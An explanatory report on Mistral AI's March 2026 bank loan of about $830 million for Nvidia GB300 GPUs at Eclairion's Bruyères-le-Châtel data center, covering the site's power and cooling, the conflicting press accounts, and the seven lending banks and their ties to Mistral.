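# Mistral's $830 million loan for Nvidia chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel

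## What did Mistral finance, and when?

Mistral AI, a French company that develops artificial intelligence models, announced on 30 March 2026 that seven banks were lending it about $830 million. The loan helps pay for 13,800 GB300 chips from the American chipmaker Nvidia, and for installing and running them in a data center built by another firm, Eclairion, at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. Mistral will use the chips to train its own and its customers' models and to run finished models for users, according to Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks.

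### Mistral and its need for chips

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023. Mensch came from Google DeepMind and the other two from Meta. The company's main products are language models, which read and write text and computer code. Many are open models, which means anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and run the model on their own machines. Because these downloads can be free, Mistral earns its income from proprietary models, a chatbot, and adapting models to the documents and procedures of companies and governments. Customers include the chip-equipment maker ASML, the oil company TotalEnergies and the French and German governments, and about 60% of revenue comes from Europe, as heise's *European AI Autonomy* reported.

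Mistral was growing very fast when it borrowed. TNW's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026) put Mistral's annual recurring revenue (current subscription and contract income expressed as a yearly rate) above $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier. The loan was still roughly twice that annual figure.

Mistral needs so much hardware because a language model produces text by arithmetic, mostly by multiplying very large tables of numbers. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so a GPU, or graphics processing unit, can do thousands in parallel, while an ordinary processor does only a few at a time. Models have also grown. Mistral's first, released in September 2023, had about 7 billion parameters; Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion. A model of that size does not fit in the memory of one GPU, so its operator has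 to spread it over several and connect them with a fast network.

SiliconANGLE's *LLM developer Mistral AI raises $830M in debt financing* (2026) described each GB300 as one central processor with two "Blackwell Ultra" GPUs, which could cause confusion about the size of the order. Linklaters and Mistral's law firm, Gide, both count 13,800 GPUs, so the number most likely refers to single GPUs and not to units of two.

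Training and inference put different demands on these machines. In training, a developer has the model predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. The developer repeats this a huge number of times, with thousands of GPUs working on a single job for weeks or months. In inference, the parameters stay fixed, and the GPUs compute an answer each time somebody uses the model. Each answer takes very little computing, but requests continue for as long as the product has users.

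For anyone lending against the chips, training Mistral's own models differs from serving customers partly in when the money comes in. Mistral spends money to train a model it hopes to sell later, while customers who pay for inference or rent GPUs to train their own models bring in revenue as the machines run.

### From renting computers to renting them out

For most of its short history, Mistral rented computing power from cloud providers. TNW reported that it relied on Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and CoreWeave both to run its models and to give customers access to GPUs. Renting spared Mistral the cost of buying chips but exposed it to prices and shortages in a market that others controlled. "GPU hardware is expensive and scarce," the company wrote in *Mistral Compute* (2025), the text that launched its own computing business.

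Mistral took its first step away from renting in February 2025, when it announced a plan for its own cluster in Essonne, the department south of Paris that includes Bruyères-le-Châtel. Capacity's *Europe's OpenAI rival Mistral to build billion-euro data centre in Paris* described a cluster to support Mistral's training. Within months, Mistral also planned to sell computing time to others. It approved the concept in April 2025 and began buying equipment, according to the timeline in Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*.

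Mistral then publicly launched Mistral Compute on 11 June 2025 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. AFP's *Nvidia marks Paris tech fair with Europe AI push* (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced a multi-billion-dollar partnership with Mistral there, and that President Emmanuel Macron called it "historic". Mistral Compute sells access to computing capacity that Mistral runs. Customers can install their own software on bare servers or use a service fully managed by Mistral. In the launch text, Mistral promised tens of thousands of GPUs and argued that the ownership of AI infrastructure should not rest with "two or three powerful companies". It presented itself as an alternative for countries and firms that did not want to depend on American or Chinese providers.

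Mistral Compute turned computing from solely an expense for Mistral into a product it could also sell. For the machines it bought, Mistral also took on a risk that cloud providers bear, since it had to pay for the chips whether or not anyone rented them.

The banks lent to a computing business that had barely begun to serve anyone except Mistral itself. In the launch text, Mistral thanked ten partners, including the telecoms operator Orange, the railway company SNCF and the defense group Thales, but its timeline shows the first outside customers arriving in March 2026, the same month as the loan.

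The loan enlarged a fleet of NVIDIA systems that Mistral had already started to build. According to Mistral's timeline, racks of GB200s, the generation before the GB300, arrived in July 2025 and were handling live work by February 2026. NVIDIA counted 18,000 GB200 systems in this first deployment. The first GB300s arrived in December 2025, three months before the loan was announced. TNW called the loan a strategic shift for a company that had "until now" relied on cloud providers, which dates the shift too late.

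When Mistral launched Mistral Compute, it said it would continue to offer its models through the large cloud providers. But in September 2026, Mensch told reporters that Mistral intends, in the long run, to depend only on computing capacity it has built itself, according to Euronews (2026).

### A loan after years of selling shares

Until March 2026, Mistral had raised nearly all its outside money by selling shares, or equity. Investors who buy new shares gain if the company's value rises. The company never has to repay them, but its earlier owners end up with a smaller part of it. In September 2025, for example, Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, including the new money, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). The investors in that round therefore received about 14.5% of the company.

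A loan does not change who owns the company. The borrower must pay interest and repay the sum borrowed (the principal) on agreed dates, even in bad years. Lenders earn at most their interest and fees, however profitable the company becomes, so they care less about how large Mistral might become than about whether it can make each payment. In this case, they agreed to be repaid mainly from the project's income and assets, with only limited claims on the rest of Mistral.

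Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised Mistral since its founding, lists the company's funding rounds. With the loan put in its place, and the 2024 round split as the press reported it, the sequence looks like this:

| Date | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | Shares |
| December 2023 | €385 million | Shares |
| June 2024 | €600 million | €468 million in shares, €132 million in debt |
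| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | Shares |
| March 2026 | $830 million (€722 million) | Loan for GPUs |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | Shares |

The €722 million loan was larger than every earlier funding round except the one in September 2025. It equaled about a quarter of what Mistral had raised in the four rounds before it.

Mistral may have borrowed before the 2026 loan, although its own statement and nearly all coverage call that loan its first debt financing. TNW's *French AI darling Mistral reportedly almost triples valuation to €5.8B* (2024) and van Best's *Mistral AI raises €600 million needed to realise AI ambitions* (2024) both reported that €132 million of the 2024 round was debt. Both accounts go back to the Financial Times, so they count as one piece of evidence, and Mistral had issued no official statement when TNW published. If the report is right, the 2026 loan was the company's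 first fundraising that consisted entirely of debt, which is probably what it means by "first".

### Conflicting dates and amounts

Mistral announced the loan on Monday 30 March 2026. Mukherjee and Marchandon reported it for Reuters that day, using information Mistral had given the news agency before its own announcement. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures first debt raise of $830M* (2026) carries the same date and reports that Mistral disclosed the loan "today".

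Some accounts nevertheless date the loan to late May. The likely cause is the AI Now Summit, where Mistral presented new products and partnerships on 28 May 2026. News reports from those days repeated the loan as background, sometimes without making clear that it was two months old. NDTV, in an article about Mensch's interest in designing Mistral's own chips, wrote that the company "has now raised" the $830 million, which a reader could easily take for that week's news. Readers could also have confused the loan with a data center announcement that Mistral did make at the summit, for a smaller site at Les Ulis, also in Essonne. Mistral AI's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026), the company's own summary, covers Les Ulis and work for Airbus, BMW and ASML, but does not list the loan among the announcements.

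The reported amounts differ mostly because of currency. Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*, gave the sum as $830 million or €722 million, which implies an exchange rate of about $1.15 to the euro. Techzine reported €723 million, a difference due to rounding or the day's rate. *Mistral Secures $830M Debt to Build Paris Data Center* (gentic.news, 2026) gave "€830 million ($830 million)", which is a mistake, since €830 million would have been worth about $954 million at Laurent's exchange rate.

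The $830 million is a rounded total. According to Gide, Mistral borrowed about $720 million plus about €94 million. At Laurent's exchange rate, the euro part is worth $108 million, which brings the total to $828 million.

### What the money pays for

Many reports said that Mistral had borrowed to build a data center. SiliconANGLE wrote that the company would use the funds "to build a data center" in a Paris suburb, and heise wrote that the money would go into construction. This wording suggests that the loan would pay for land, concrete and power connections, and that it was secured by a building that will stand for decades.

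Linklaters, one of the law firms that worked on the loan, called it a financing for the "installation, operation and maintenance" of Nvidia equipment. Gide, another of the firms, wrote that it would contribute to Mistral's purchase of the 13,800 GPUs and to the development of its computing capacity at the site. Mistral's own statement, which the French chamber of commerce in Singapore reposted as *AI Infrastructure Company Secures $830M Debt Financing to Scale Data Center Capacity*, said the loan would support "the operation of its data center" and finance the Nvidia hardware. None of the three mentions constructing a building. On the day of the announcement, Laurent correctly wrote that the loan was for equipping a data center with chips, and that Eclairion built the data center and Mistral uses it.

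The distinction matters because a building can outlast several generations of computers. The loan is for the GB300s, and Mistral will have to earn back much of their cost before newer chips drive down the price of computing time on them.

The descriptions of the loan do not establish what Mistral paid per GPU. The $830 million works out to about $60,000 for each of the 13,800 GPUs, but Linklaters' wording also covers installation, operation and maintenance. Part of the money may therefore go to costs other than the chips, which would put the hardware price below $60,000 per GPU. Gide's word "contribute" leaves open that Mistral paid some of the purchase price from its own funds, which would put the price above that figure.

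## What stands at Bruyères-le-Châtel, and who owns it?

Eclairion, a French company that builds data centers for computers that need a lot of power, owns and runs the site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, as DCD's *Mistral AI raises $830m in debt financing for data center in Paris* (2026) reported. Mistral only leases space there for its GPUs, although Linklaters referred to "Mistral AI's data centre".

### Landlord and tenant

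In this arrangement, which the industry calls colocation, a company rents space, power and cooling for its own machines in someone else's data center. The landlord obtains the grid connection, converts the electricity to the right voltage, removes the heat and guards the site, while the tenant brings the computers and decides what runs on them. Power is usually scarcer than floor space, so rents tend to depend on how many kilowatts a tenant reserves. Mistral's rent is not public, but Mistral presumably has to pay it from the same income it uses to repay the banks.

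Eclairion was a colocation business before Mistral arrived. In their conference presentation *Les applications de l'IA dans la recherche et l'industrie*, Sabatino and Huot (2024), the company's president and head of development, described Eclairion as France's first computing center devoted to colocating high-density computers in container modules. They hoped to attract start-ups as well as Europe's 200 largest corporate groups.

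High Performance Capital, or HPC Group, an investment firm with roots in the hotel and restaurant trade, owns Eclairion. The asset manager Tikehau Capital put in €110 million in November 2023 and another €50 million in early 2025, according to DCD's *French data center firm Eclairion raises €50m, hosts Mistral AI cluster*. Eclairion's chief executive, Arnaud Lépinois, says in Omnes' *3 Questions to Arnaud Lepinois, Eclairion CEO* (2026) that Omnes has also been involved "from day one", but the interview does not give the size of any stake.

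Mistral's €722 million loan is about four and a half times what Tikehau had invested in Eclairion. This suggests roughly how much more the computers cost than the structure that houses them, although Tikehau's money may not have covered the whole site.

It is less clear who owns the containers that hold the racks, and the pipes and electrical equipment inside them. They could belong to Eclairion as part of the building, or to Mistral as part of its installation. If Mistral owns them, some of the loan may have paid for them, since Linklaters describes the loan as covering installation as well as GPUs.

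### A data center made of containers

The site covers four hectares next to the grounds of a 19th-century castle, part of which is a retreat for artists. It is also close to the military division of France's atomic energy commission, which uses supercomputers to simulate nuclear weapons. *New Colocation Hosting Company* (Sabatino and Huot, 2023) presented these surroundings as an advantage and set out plans for a site for scientific computing, defense and industry, with AI as one of several uses.

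Eclairion built four steel platforms of 2,500 square meters each to hold containers full of computers, instead of large halls full of racks. In the 2023 design, the platforms had room for up to 160 containers, with technical rooms underneath. When a reporter visited in April 2025 for DCD's *Vive la révolution* (2025), all four platforms were still empty. Mistral was to occupy two of them, with 66 containers that would each hold 20 racks and draw 600 kilowatts.

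A container can arrive with its racks already inside, and workers then connect it to power and cooling water. When the computers become outdated, Eclairion can replace the whole container. DCD saw a demonstration container that the carmaker Renault had previously used for crash simulations. Lépinois argued that data centers need this flexibility because the machines change every 18 months. But the flexibility has limits. During DCD's visit, workers were digging up tarmac beneath a platform because the transformers for Mistral's GPUs were 30 centimeters bigger than older ones and would not fit.

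The GPUs need unusual cooling because they are packed so tightly. A rack in an ordinary data center often draws less than 10 kilowatts, while Eclairion advertised room for racks of 30 to 200 kilowatts. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, and at these densities fans cannot move enough air to keep the chips cool. In direct liquid cooling, pipes bring liquid to metal plates on the chips, and the liquid carries the heat out of the rack. The liquid works even when fairly warm, so outside air can often cool it again without refrigeration.

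Eclairion's 2023 design gave each customer its own warm-water circuit for this purpose. A shared chilled-water system, with 20 chillers and four spares, was to serve equipment that needed colder water. Sabatino and Huot aimed for an annual average power usage effectiveness below 1.30. This is the ratio of all the electricity a site uses to the electricity that reaches its computers, so at 1.30 a site uses another 30% on top of what the computers use, mostly for cooling.

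Mistral's power was to come through two dedicated substations run by Enedis, the main operator of France's local electricity networks. They supply 40 megawatts, which matches the 39.6-megawatt total for 66 containers at 600 kilowatts each. Huot told DCD that another 60 megawatts would arrive by 2027 from RTE, which runs the high-voltage grid.

The 2023 design included nine diesel or gas backup generators, one of them a spare, with a combined output of up to 20 megawatts, half of what Mistral was to draw. If Eclairion kept to that design, a long power cut would stop part of the cluster. Developers regularly save a training run's progress, so they could restart it from the last saved point. But customers waiting for answers from a model would notice at once, unless Mistral could send their requests to another site.

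### From ten containers to Mistral's cluster

Eclairion's plans were small when it started in 2021. Huot recalled that one megawatt was a good amount of power for a customer then, and the company had 10 megawatts ready for ten containers. By 2023 it was advertising 60 megawatts. In May 2024, Sabatino and Huot expected the site to open midyear.

Mistral and Eclairion reached their deal in the summer of 2024. According to DCD's feature, the French government had been asking data center companies to help Mistral find enough computing power in France so that it would not have to go elsewhere in Europe. Huot said no other site in France could offer 40 megawatts in 2025. Mistral would use all the power that Eclairion then had, but only half of the space.

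The agreement became public in February 2025, around the time of President Macron's AI summit in Paris. Data Center Map's directory entry, *Eclairion Bruyères-le-Châtel*, dates the lease to 16 February, though this may be the date of the news. The companies called it a multi-year agreement and named Nvidia and the server maker Dell as technology partners, but did not say how much space Mistral was taking.

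Soon afterwards Fluidstack, a cloud company founded in Oxford in 2017, set out a more detailed plan. It planned to build "Europe's largest GPU supercomputer" for Mistral at Eclairion's 40-megawatt site. The first part would be running by the summer of 2025, with more to follow that year. Fluidstack designed the cluster to grow beyond 18,000 GPUs, and the site would eventually expand to more than 100 megawatts.

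DCD's feature, however, reported that the hardware in the 66 containers would come from Scaleway, a French cloud provider. According to the feature, Mistral was working with Scaleway and Eclairion to bring 18,000 GB200s online in 2025. Fluidstack's announcement does not mention Scaleway. The matching number suggests that both accounts describe the same cluster, so the two firms may have had different roles in it, or Scaleway may have taken over some of Fluidstack's. When Mistral announced the loan in March 2026, DCD asked whether the Scaleway deal still stood and had received no answer by publication.

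The opening date slipped several times. Fluidstack had promised a start in summer 2025. When DCD visited in April 2025, the GPUs were due in June and the data center was due to start before the end of the year. By March 2026, the target was the end of June 2026. Mistral and Eclairion have not explained the delay. The larger transformers, Fluidstack's departure or a decision to wait for newer chips may have contributed.

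DCD inferred from the loan announcement that Mistral had chosen GB300s instead of the planned GB200s. That is probably correct for this site, at least in part, but misleading for Mistral as a whole, which bought both generations.

### What changed when Fluidstack left

Bloomberg reported on 18 March 2026 that Fluidstack was withdrawing from two projects in France, as summarized in The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026). One was its work for Mistral and Eclairion. The other, larger project was a planned €10 billion, one-gigawatt data center at Bosquel in northern France, for which the authorities then had to look for another developer. Fluidstack had found bigger contracts in the United States, including a $50 billion agreement with the AI company Anthropic.

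Fluidstack's withdrawal did much less damage at Bruyères-le-Châtel than at Bosquel, where it was the proposed developer and its departure left nobody to build the data center. At Bruyères-le-Châtel, Eclairion still owned the platforms and the power connection, and Mistral was still the tenant. The project did lose the company that was supposed to turn thousands of GPUs into one working cluster, which includes wiring the network, installing software and finding faulty parts.

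Mistral may also have lost a source of hardware. Fluidstack had a separate agreement with the Australian financial group Macquarie to finance GPUs for European AI laboratories, so it may have intended to rent GPUs to Mistral. Under the 2026 arrangement, Mistral buys them.

By then Mistral had some experience of its own, having run an early version of its cloud software on GB200s in December 2025. It is not clear who took over Fluidstack's work. Laurent noticed that Mistral named no industrial partners when it announced the loan and did not explain how it would install the GB300s.

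A post on social media says that Mistral took out the loan to rescue the project, but this is unproven. Mistral did announce the loan only 12 days after Bloomberg's report, but banks need far longer than that to examine and negotiate a loan of this kind, and some GB300s had reached Mistral in December. Fluidstack could have left months before Bloomberg found out, however, so the dates do not disprove the claim. Linklaters and Gide do not mention a rescue, but law firms advertising their work would be unlikely to.

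### What the 44 megawatts refer to

Almost every account of the loan includes a figure of 44 megawatts, but they attach it to different things:

| Source | What has, or will have, 44 MW |
|---|---|
| FCC Singapore, reposting Mistral's statement | The site's powered capacity |
| Linklaters | Mistral's powered capacity |
| Laurent | The computing power installed at the site and, later in the article, the computing power available to Mistral |
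| heise | "Installed capacity" |
| DCD | Powered capacity that Mistral gains along with the GPUs |
| NVIDIA | The new data center |

The figure could therefore describe the 13,800 GPUs alone, everything at Bruyères-le-Châtel, or everything Mistral operates anywhere. Some arithmetic helps to narrow this down.

Nvidia normally installs GB300s in racks of 72, so 13,800 of them fill 192 racks, the last one only partly. If these racks used all 44 megawatts, each would draw about 229 kilowatts. That is more than the 200 kilowatts that Eclairion gave as its upper limit, and far more than a GB300 rack needs. Assume that a rack draws 140 kilowatts at full load, which is typical for this generation:

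192 racks × 140 kilowatts ≈ 27 megawatts

This is about 60% of 44 megawatts. Changing the assumption by 10 kilowatts per rack moves the total by less than 2 megawatts.

The GPU racks also need network switches, storage and some ordinary servers. If these add 15%, which is only a guess, the cluster's computers draw about 31 megawatts. Cooling at Eclairion's target ratio of 1.30 brings the total to about 40 megawatts, which is nearly all of the 44 megawatts if that figure includes cooling. But Laurent wrote of "puissance IT", the power that reaches the computers, which excludes cooling. In that case, about 13 megawatts are left for other machines or as a reserve. Laurent also pointed out that Mistral had not stated how much of the 44 megawatts the GB300s would use.

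The cluster clearly fits into the space and power that Eclairion had set aside for the 2025 container plan, though Mistral may have changed the layout since then. Each 600-kilowatt container can power only four GB300 racks, so most of its 20 positions would have to hold equipment that draws less power or stay empty. The 192 racks would need at least 48 of the 66 containers, which leaves 18, with almost 11 megawatts between them.

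Linklaters' wording makes 44 megawatts the total for Mistral, which is harder to reconcile with the GB200s. The 18,000 GB200s that NVIDIA counted would fill 250 racks and, at about 120 kilowatts per rack, draw 30 megawatts. The two generations of chips together would need 57 megawatts before networks and cooling, so 44 megawatts cannot cover both unless Mistral runs some of the GB200s in capacity that it does not count as its own.

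Most plausibly, 44 megawatts is the power available to Mistral at Bruyères-le-Châtel, and the chips bought with the loan use most but not all of it. This reading fits Mistral's statement and NVIDIA's description, and the figure is close to the 40 megawatts in the original plan.

### Where the older GPUs are

Mistral's timeline does not give the location of the 18,000 GB200s. They were working in February 2026, when Mistral's Swedish site was still "in motion" and three months before Mistral announced its site at Les Ulis. They must therefore have been at Bruyères-le-Châtel or at a site Mistral has not named.

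Some evidence suggests that at least a few of the GB200s were at Bruyères-le-Châtel. They reached Mistral in July 2025, a month after the first GPUs were due at the site. Mistral also said that the new chips would be "increasing" the site's powered capacity to 44 megawatts, which suggests that it already had some. However, if all 18,000 GB200s were there, only 14 megawatts would be left for the new GB300s, about half of what they need.

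Another possible explanation is that Mistral may have installed 4,200 GB200s at the site and then chosen GB300s for the rest of the cluster. The 2025 plan was for 18,000 GPUs, and the loan helps pay for 13,800, which leaves 4,200. With that mix, all 18,000 would draw about 34 megawatts, or 39 with the same allowance for networks and storage, so they would fit at the site. NVIDIA's "18,000 NVIDIA GB200 systems" would then be the planned total, repeated as if Mistral had installed it. This is a guess from arithmetic, and no source reports such a split. The simpler possibility is that NVIDIA's count is correct and most of the GB200s are somewhere else.

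### Were the new GPUs running by late 2026?

Mistral's target was the second quarter of 2026, but reports from the last weeks of that quarter conflict. On 29 May, w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) called Bruyères-le-Châtel an "existing 40 MW training site". Four days later, DCD's *EDF selects SoftBank and Eclairion to deliver AI data center projects* (2026) reported that Eclairion was still developing the site, which "will host" Mistral's equipment. In June, NVIDIA also wrote that Mistral "is building" the data center.

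DCD and NVIDIA are better sources here than w.media. DCD had followed the site since early 2025 and had sent a reporter there, and NVIDIA supplied the chips. w.media mentioned Bruyères-le-Châtel only in passing, in an article about Les Ulis, and its 40-megawatt figure is from the 2025 plan. NVIDIA's post has a flaw too, since it places the town in northern France. Both descriptions could also have been partly true, with some GPUs running on one platform while builders were still working on the other.

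NVIDIA's wording led to a further mistake. Its post describes the 44-megawatt data center as under construction and, in the next sentence, mentions a first deployment of 18,000 GB200 systems that was "already operational". TechDefused's *France switches on new AI computing infrastructure built on NVIDIA chips* reported that the 44-megawatt data center was already operating with 18,000 GB200s. This wrongly implies that the project the banks had financed was complete, and the loan was for different chips.

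Mistral offers GB300s to customers on its cloud page, alongside GB200s and a related chip, the B300. Given this and the first deliveries in December 2025, some GB300s are probably in use, but this evidence does not show how many or whether they are at Bruyères-le-Châtel. It remains unconfirmed whether Mistral met the June target and whether all 13,800 GPUs were running by late 2026.

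## Who are the seven lenders?

Gide lists the seven lenders by their legal names as BNP Paribas, Bpifrance, Crédit Agricole Corporate and Investment Bank (Crédit Agricole CIB), HSBC Continental Europe, La Banque Postale, MUFG Bank and Natixis. Mistral named the same seven in its announcement, which Pulse 2.0's *Mistral AI* quotes. Their repayment depends mainly on the project's income, so they have a stake in how soon the GPUs start to earn money.

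Two of them, Bpifrance and La Banque Postale, are in French public hands. At least six have some other tie to Mistral, either directly or through their parent group:

| Lender | Who controls it | Ties to Mistral besides the loan |
|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas | No single shareholder | Customer and research partner, probably a shareholder |
| Bpifrance | The French state and Caisse des Dépôts | Shareholder |
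| Crédit Agricole CIB | The Crédit Agricole group, a cooperative | Group partnership announced in October 2026 |
| HSBC Continental Europe | HSBC Holdings, London | Group partnership announced in December 2025 |
| La Banque Postale | La Poste, which belongs to Caisse des Dépôts and the state | Customer, with a three-year contract from May 2026 |
| MUFG Bank | Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group, Tokyo | Unclear |
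| Natixis | BPCE, a cooperative group | BPCE uses Mistral's models |

### Who owns the banks

Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution that invests for the long term, has a stake in both public lenders. It owns about half of Bpifrance, and the French state owns nearly all the rest. Caisse des Dépôts also owns about two thirds of the postal company La Poste, the parent of La Banque Postale, and the state owns the remaining third. Laurent mistakenly counted La Banque Postale among five "private" lenders.

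Bpifrance lends to companies but, unusually for a bank, also buys shares in them and runs France's export insurance. Its annual review, *Bilan d'activité 2025* (2026), reports nearly €21 billion of lending in 2025, a record. Even a large part of Mistral's loan would therefore be small compared with a year's lending.

Crédit Agricole CIB and Natixis are the investment banking arms of two cooperative groups. Local customers own shares in Crédit Agricole's Regional Banks, which hold most of Crédit Agricole S.A., the investment bank's listed parent. Crédit Agricole (2025) counts the listed company and the Regional Banks as one group. BPCE controls Natixis, as Jimenez (2026) wrote in *Natixis, el arma de BPCE para llevar a Sabadell a otra liga*. The Banque Populaire and Caisse d'Epargne regional banks own BPCE.

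BNP Paribas is a listed company without a controlling shareholder. HSBC Continental Europe is the Paris-based subsidiary of a British group, so Laurent's description of MUFG as the only foreign lender is correct only if HSBC counts as French. The Energy Mag's *Mistral AI Secures $830 Million Debt Deal for France AI Data Center* (2026) identified MUFG Bank as the main bank of Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group.

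### Shareholders and customers among the lenders

Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B* names Bpifrance as an existing investor in Mistral that bought more shares in September 2025. The size of its stake is unclear. Samsung led a €3 billion share sale in September 2026 (Euronews, *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round*, 2026), which will have reduced Bpifrance's percentage stake unless it bought enough new shares to maintain it.

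Bpifrance is both an owner of Mistral and a lender to it, and those interests can conflict. As a shareholder, it gains if Mistral takes risks and grows enormously, but as a lender it would rather Mistral kept enough cash to repay the loan. If Mistral asked for more time to repay, Bpifrance would have a reason to agree that a bank without shares would not have.

BNP Paribas may be in the same position. Value the Markets' *BNP Paribas Expands AI Partnership to Bolster Cybersecurity Measures* calls the bank "a significant investor in" Mistral. The article is a weak source, and the bank's own announcement of its renewed partnership does not mention a shareholding. But press reports on Mistral's December 2023 funding round listed BNP Paribas among the investors, so the article is probably right at least that the bank invested.

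BNP Paribas has also been a Mistral customer the longest. It began working with Mistral in 2023, signed a first contract in 2024 and renewed the partnership for three years in May 2026, according to BNP Paribas (2026). The bank's example of its work with Mistral's models is a generative AI assistant that its online bank, Hello bank!, makes available to more than a million clients.

HSBC announced its partnership with Mistral in December 2025, about four months before the loan. One planned use was analyzing "complex and document-heavy" lending.

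La Banque Postale had tested Mistral's products for a year before it signed its contract on 6 May 2026, five weeks after the loan. It planned to give them to 5,000 employees in 2026 and later to everyone at the bank (La Banque Postale, 2026). Crédit Agricole followed on 20 October 2026 with a partnership that covers cybersecurity and a chatbot for customers of its local banks (ABC Bourse, *Crédit Agricole s'allie à Mistral pour accélérer le déploiement de l'IA*, 2026).

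Natixis has a looser tie to Mistral. Its parent, Groupe BPCE, runs an in-house AI tool called MAiA, which uses models from several companies, including Mistral. The tool handles more than two million requests a month, according to the group's *The BPCE Group is accelerating the adoption of generative artificial intelligence*.

These contracts let some of the banks see, before they lent, whether Mistral's models worked and whether their own staff used them. An outside lender would have had to find this out from Mistral or its customers. La Banque Postale is installing the models in its own data center, HSBC wanted models it could host itself, and BNP Paribas put them on its internal systems. Such customers pay Mistral for software and engineers but need few, if any, of its GPUs, so the contracts don't show that the banks will fill the new data center and thereby repay their own loan. BNP Paribas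 did say that it would "explore" Mistral Compute, but that does not commit it to buying anything.

The order of events is not evidence that any bank received a contract in return for lending, or promised to become a customer to take part in the loan. BNP Paribas and HSBC were partners before the loan. The later agreements are easily explained, since large French banks were adopting AI anyway and Mistral was the leading French supplier.

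### How seven banks share one loan

A syndicate is a group of banks that lends to one borrower under a single contract. HSBC, with assets of $3,234 billion in September 2025, could have lent Mistral the whole sum alone. Banks share loans like this to limit their losses if a borrower fails, particularly when they have little experience with that kind of project.

The work usually starts with one or more arrangers, who negotiate the main terms with the borrower, organize the examination of the project and bring in other banks. Sometimes the arrangers first promise the full amount, then pass parts of it on to other banks and keep whatever they cannot place. In a smaller group, the banks may instead negotiate together from the beginning, with each committing only its own part.

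Each bank then owes the borrower only its own share, so if one failed to pay, the other six would not normally have to make up the difference. The borrower pays an agent, usually one of the lenders, which divides the money in proportion to the shares, passes on financial reports and collects votes when the borrower asks for a change. A security agent, often the same bank, holds the claims on the project's assets for all the lenders, so that no single lender can seize the equipment ahead of the others.

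The individual shares in Mistral's loan are not public, and neither are the names of the arrangers and agents. An equal split would come to about €103 million per bank:

€722 million ÷ 7 ≈ €103 million

European loan contracts commonly require lenders with two thirds of the money to approve a change, and all lenders to approve a lower interest rate or later repayment. If this loan had those terms and the seven banks held equal shares, five banks would be enough to approve an ordinary change. Bpifrance and La Banque Postale would hold 29% between them, so they could not force a decision or block an ordinary one by themselves.

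The real split may be quite different, especially since the loan has a dollar tranche and a euro tranche, and a bank doesn't have to take part in both. For example, if the two public banks supplied only the €94 million euro tranche, their share would be 13% of the total. It could also be much higher than 29%.

AlgeriaTech reported that Bpifrance led the group. Neither law firm confirms this, and the claim may come from the order of the names. Gide's list is alphabetical. Mistral and Linklaters use almost the same order but move Bpifrance from second to first. That could mean Bpifrance had a leading role, or it could be a courtesy to a public bank that also owns part of the borrower.

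### Did the French state support the loan?

The state took part indirectly, through two banks that it and Caisse des Dépôts own. This does not establish whether it also gave a guarantee to pay the banks if Mistral did not, or a subsidy such as a grant or a below-market interest rate.

There is no evidence that the loan involved state aid or a state guarantee. Linklaters and Gide describe it without mentioning public support, and Linklaters calls all seven lenders "commercial banks", including Bpifrance, which suggests that Bpifrance lent as a bank rather than to provide aid. Linklaters also presents the transaction as proof that lenders can finance GPUs on a limited-recourse basis. The loan would be much weaker proof if the state had promised to cover the losses, and a careful law firm would probably have described it differently.

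Both announcements are short and leave out nearly all the terms, so there could still be a guarantee that they don't mention. A discount from Bpifrance alone would be even harder for outsiders to detect.

European Union law gives Bpifrance a reason to avoid such a discount. Public money that favors one company can count as state aid, which requires European Commission approval unless an exemption applies. A public bank's loan normally does not count as aid if private banks lend at the same time, on the same terms, and provide a substantial part of the money. Lending on equal terms would have been simplest for Bpifrance, although it is unknown whether all seven banks received the same terms.

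The European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, is not one of the seven, and its proposed loan to Mistral is separate from this one.

### Commercial judgment or industrial policy?

The seven banks may have lent because they expected a reasonable profit for the risk, or the risk may have become acceptable only because the French state wanted the project to go ahead. Both explanations can be partly true, but they have different consequences for other European AI companies. If the banks lent on the project's merits, another company with good customers could hope for a similar loan. If they relied on the state's interest in Mistral, a company without that backing would find it much harder to borrow.

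The list of lenders supports the commercial explanation. Five of the seven do not belong to the French state, and HSBC's owners in London and MUFG's in Tokyo have no obvious reason to lose money for French industrial policy. The banks also had a business interest in AI. Groupe BPCE describes its data center financing as part of a large investment in AI infrastructure, and The Energy Mag described the loan as part of a wider wave of borrowing for AI.

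However, a bank does not need to be very confident to join a loan of this size. An equal share would be about $119 million, or roughly 1/27,000 of HSBC's assets. A large bank can take that risk to gain experience with a new type of loan, or to get to know a company that may later pay it for bigger work, such as a stock market listing. These are commercial reasons too, but a bank could have them without finding the loan attractive on its own.

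The case for seeing the loan as industrial policy starts with Caisse des Dépôts, a public group that owns part of two of the lenders and, through Bpifrance, a small share of Mistral. It has committed €18 billion by 2030 to a plan for digital technology and sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. La Banque Postale linked its customer contract with Mistral to this plan, but did not link the loan to it. In May 2026, Caisse des Dépôts (2026) also announced that the whole group had committed to working with Mistral.

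Private banks could reasonably expect a government that had already helped Mistral look for a site, and whose banks would share any losses, to help again if the project ran into trouble. No lender could enforce that expectation in court, but it could still have made a bank more willing to lend or to accept a lower interest rate. Linklaters called access to domestically owned GPUs a "strategic imperative" for European governments, which may suggest that more than cash flows mattered, although law firms tend to present their work as important.

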